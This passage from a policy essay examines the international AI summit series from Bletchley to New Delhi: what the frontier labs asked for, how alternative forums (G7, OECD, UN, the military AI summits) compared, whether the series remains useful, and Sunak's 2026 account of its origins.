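When Amodei complained after the Paris summit, he assumed there would be another. Anthropic published his list of three subjects for the next one: how democracies could stay ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on jobs and the economy.

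Two Google DeepMind employees, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, were among the 30 people who wrote the Oxford memo of January 2025, as was Henry de Zoete, who had led Downing Street's work on Bletchley. The memo recommended a core group of leading AI countries, with the biggest labs taking part or at least observing. This is decent evidence that some people at a frontier lab wanted the series to last and to include companies like theirs, though not every author agreed with every recommendation.

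The labs did badly here by the standard of preference attainment. Lue asked for a focus on frontier safety, but the next host dropped it. Amodei asked for security risks to be a central subject in 2026, but the leaders in New Delhi left frontier AI out of their declaration. The labs may not have minded much, because they got to promote their products and faced no new rules. But if they had driven the series, its agenda would probably have been closer to what they asked for.

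### Could another forum have done the same?

Some critics complained in 2023 that Britain was adding another process to a crowded field, as Chatham House noted. There were at least four alternatives, which can be compared by whether each could have produced a meeting of leaders on frontier risk that included China, an international scientific report, and government bodies to test models.

China was only partly included at Bletchley. It signed the declaration and took part in a ministers' meeting on the second day, but Sunak's leaders' session that day was only for "like-minded" countries. Clifford told MPs that this had always been the plan.

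| Forum in 2023 | Leaders' meeting on frontier risk, with China | Scientific report | Government testing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Leaders, but no China | Possible without China | Plausible among members |
| OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | Unlikely, and no China | Plausible without China | Could have helped with common methods |
| United Nations | Possible, but slow | Yes, but later | Unlikely |
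| Dutch and Korean summits on military AI | China took part, but the subject was warfare | Only on military uses | Unlikely |

The G7 was the closest substitute for the part that Britain did with its allies. Its leaders met every year, and by the time of Bletchley it had a voluntary code of conduct covering all stages of an AI system's life, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). It could also have encouraged testing bodies. Of the eight countries that Rachovitsa lists as having set up safety institutes by 2025, five belong to the G7: Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and France. But China is not a member, and a declaration by seven rich democracies would have had much less claim to speak for the world.

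The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI were better suited to expert work. The partnership, whose secretariat was based at the OECD, brought governments and specialists together to put principles into practice. The OECD later began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the G7's code. Their experts could probably have written a good report on frontier AI, but China isn't a member of the OECD, and presidents seldom travel for a meeting of technical experts.

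China already had a seat at the United Nations, and in autumn 2023 the secretary-general appointed a panel of experts to advise him on AI. Later events mostly support Clifford's worry that the UN would be slow. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, reports that the UN adopted its first resolution on AI in 2024, with 125 sponsors, and that its members voted in 2025 to set up an international scientific panel. Bengio's interim report had appeared the year before that vote, in May 2024.

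The same 2025 resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). So the UN eventually got its own scientific panel and ministerial talks, both covering more than frontier risk. American support would have been hard to get under Trump. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that Trump's officials had insisted the Paris statement not mention the UN.

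The Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, and both China and the United States endorsed its call for responsible use. The two rivals had therefore shown, several months before Bletchley, that they could agree on a text about dangerous uses of AI. But the summit was about how armed forces use AI, and its hosts would have had to change the subject completely to cover the general-purpose models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

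Testing bodies depended least on having the right forum, because governments mainly needed money, staff and the labs' cooperation to set them up. Britain had set up its Taskforce before it announced a summit, and the United States confirmed its plans for an institute shortly before Bletchley. The summit did give the British team a deadline for presenting early results to the guests, which Mian told MPs had been an important test. The institutes soon had their own meetings too. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* reported that the United States would bring them together in November 2024, before the Paris summit.

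None of the four forums had all of the Bletchley summit's features in 2023. Several existing bodies could each have done part of its work, but more slowly or without China.

### Does the series still add anything?

Velasco and colleagues argued in their 2025 memo that no other forum focused on the most capable AI systems. They thought regular meetings also helped turn talk into commitments by setting deadlines. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. They also credited the summits with giving safety teams more influence inside companies, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

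The Paris summit, held a month after the memo came out, weakened both arguments. The companies did have plans to present, but they presented them away from the main event, and the host had mostly stopped concentrating on the most capable systems. A July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that the series had grown but that its reliance on informal arrangements, temporary staff and each host's agenda limited its long-term effect. The update again proposed splitting the summits into two tracks, one for a small group to work on frontier AI and one for a larger group to discuss public benefits.

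Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to separate the subjects entirely. He thought that trying to bring Bletchley's aims back into the Indian summit would produce watered-down results on everything, and that countries should deal with severe risks through their own specialist channels. The New Delhi summit made his case look stronger. But specialists rarely have the power to make commitments for a government, and one of Bletchley's successes was getting heads of government to pay attention.

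The scientific report has lasted better than the agenda. Bengio's panel published the first full edition, which involved 100 experts and an advisory group from 30 countries, before the Paris summit, and a second before New Delhi. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the Partnership on AI promised to track whether governments and companies keep their summit commitments. It is a little odd that an outside organisation had to volunteer for this after four summits.

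### Sunak's account in New Delhi

In a speech at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, Sunak said he had created the series as a forum where presidents, chief executives and developers could share the latest advances and work out how to "tip the balance of this technology in favor of humanity", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026). He said the first summit "began with safety" because there were new risks to avoid and people would only get the full benefit of AI if they believed it was safe.

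He thanked South Korea, France and India for continuing the summits. He argued that the world needed a regular forum because the technology was spreading so fast. Most of the speech was about putting AI to use, with examples such as weather and soil advice for Latin American farmers and text messages for pregnant women in Kenya. He said the countries and companies that "adopt, adopt, adopt" would gain the most.

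This makes safety sound like the first topic in a much broader programme, but in 2023 it was the main subject, and Clifford had told MPs that the next two hosts had agreed to host on that basis. Sunak was a guest in New Delhi at an event about AI's benefits, and it would have been rude to tell his hosts that they had changed the subject. By then he was also advising Anthropic and Microsoft, which both benefit when more people use AI.

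Parts of his account fit what he said and did at the time. He had compared his summit to COP in June 2023, so he may well have had a regular forum in mind from the start. The objectives officials published that September also included showing how safe AI could do good around the world. He did not say who gave him the idea. He mentioned the frontier labs only to say he was proud that they were letting the AI Security Institute test their models before release.
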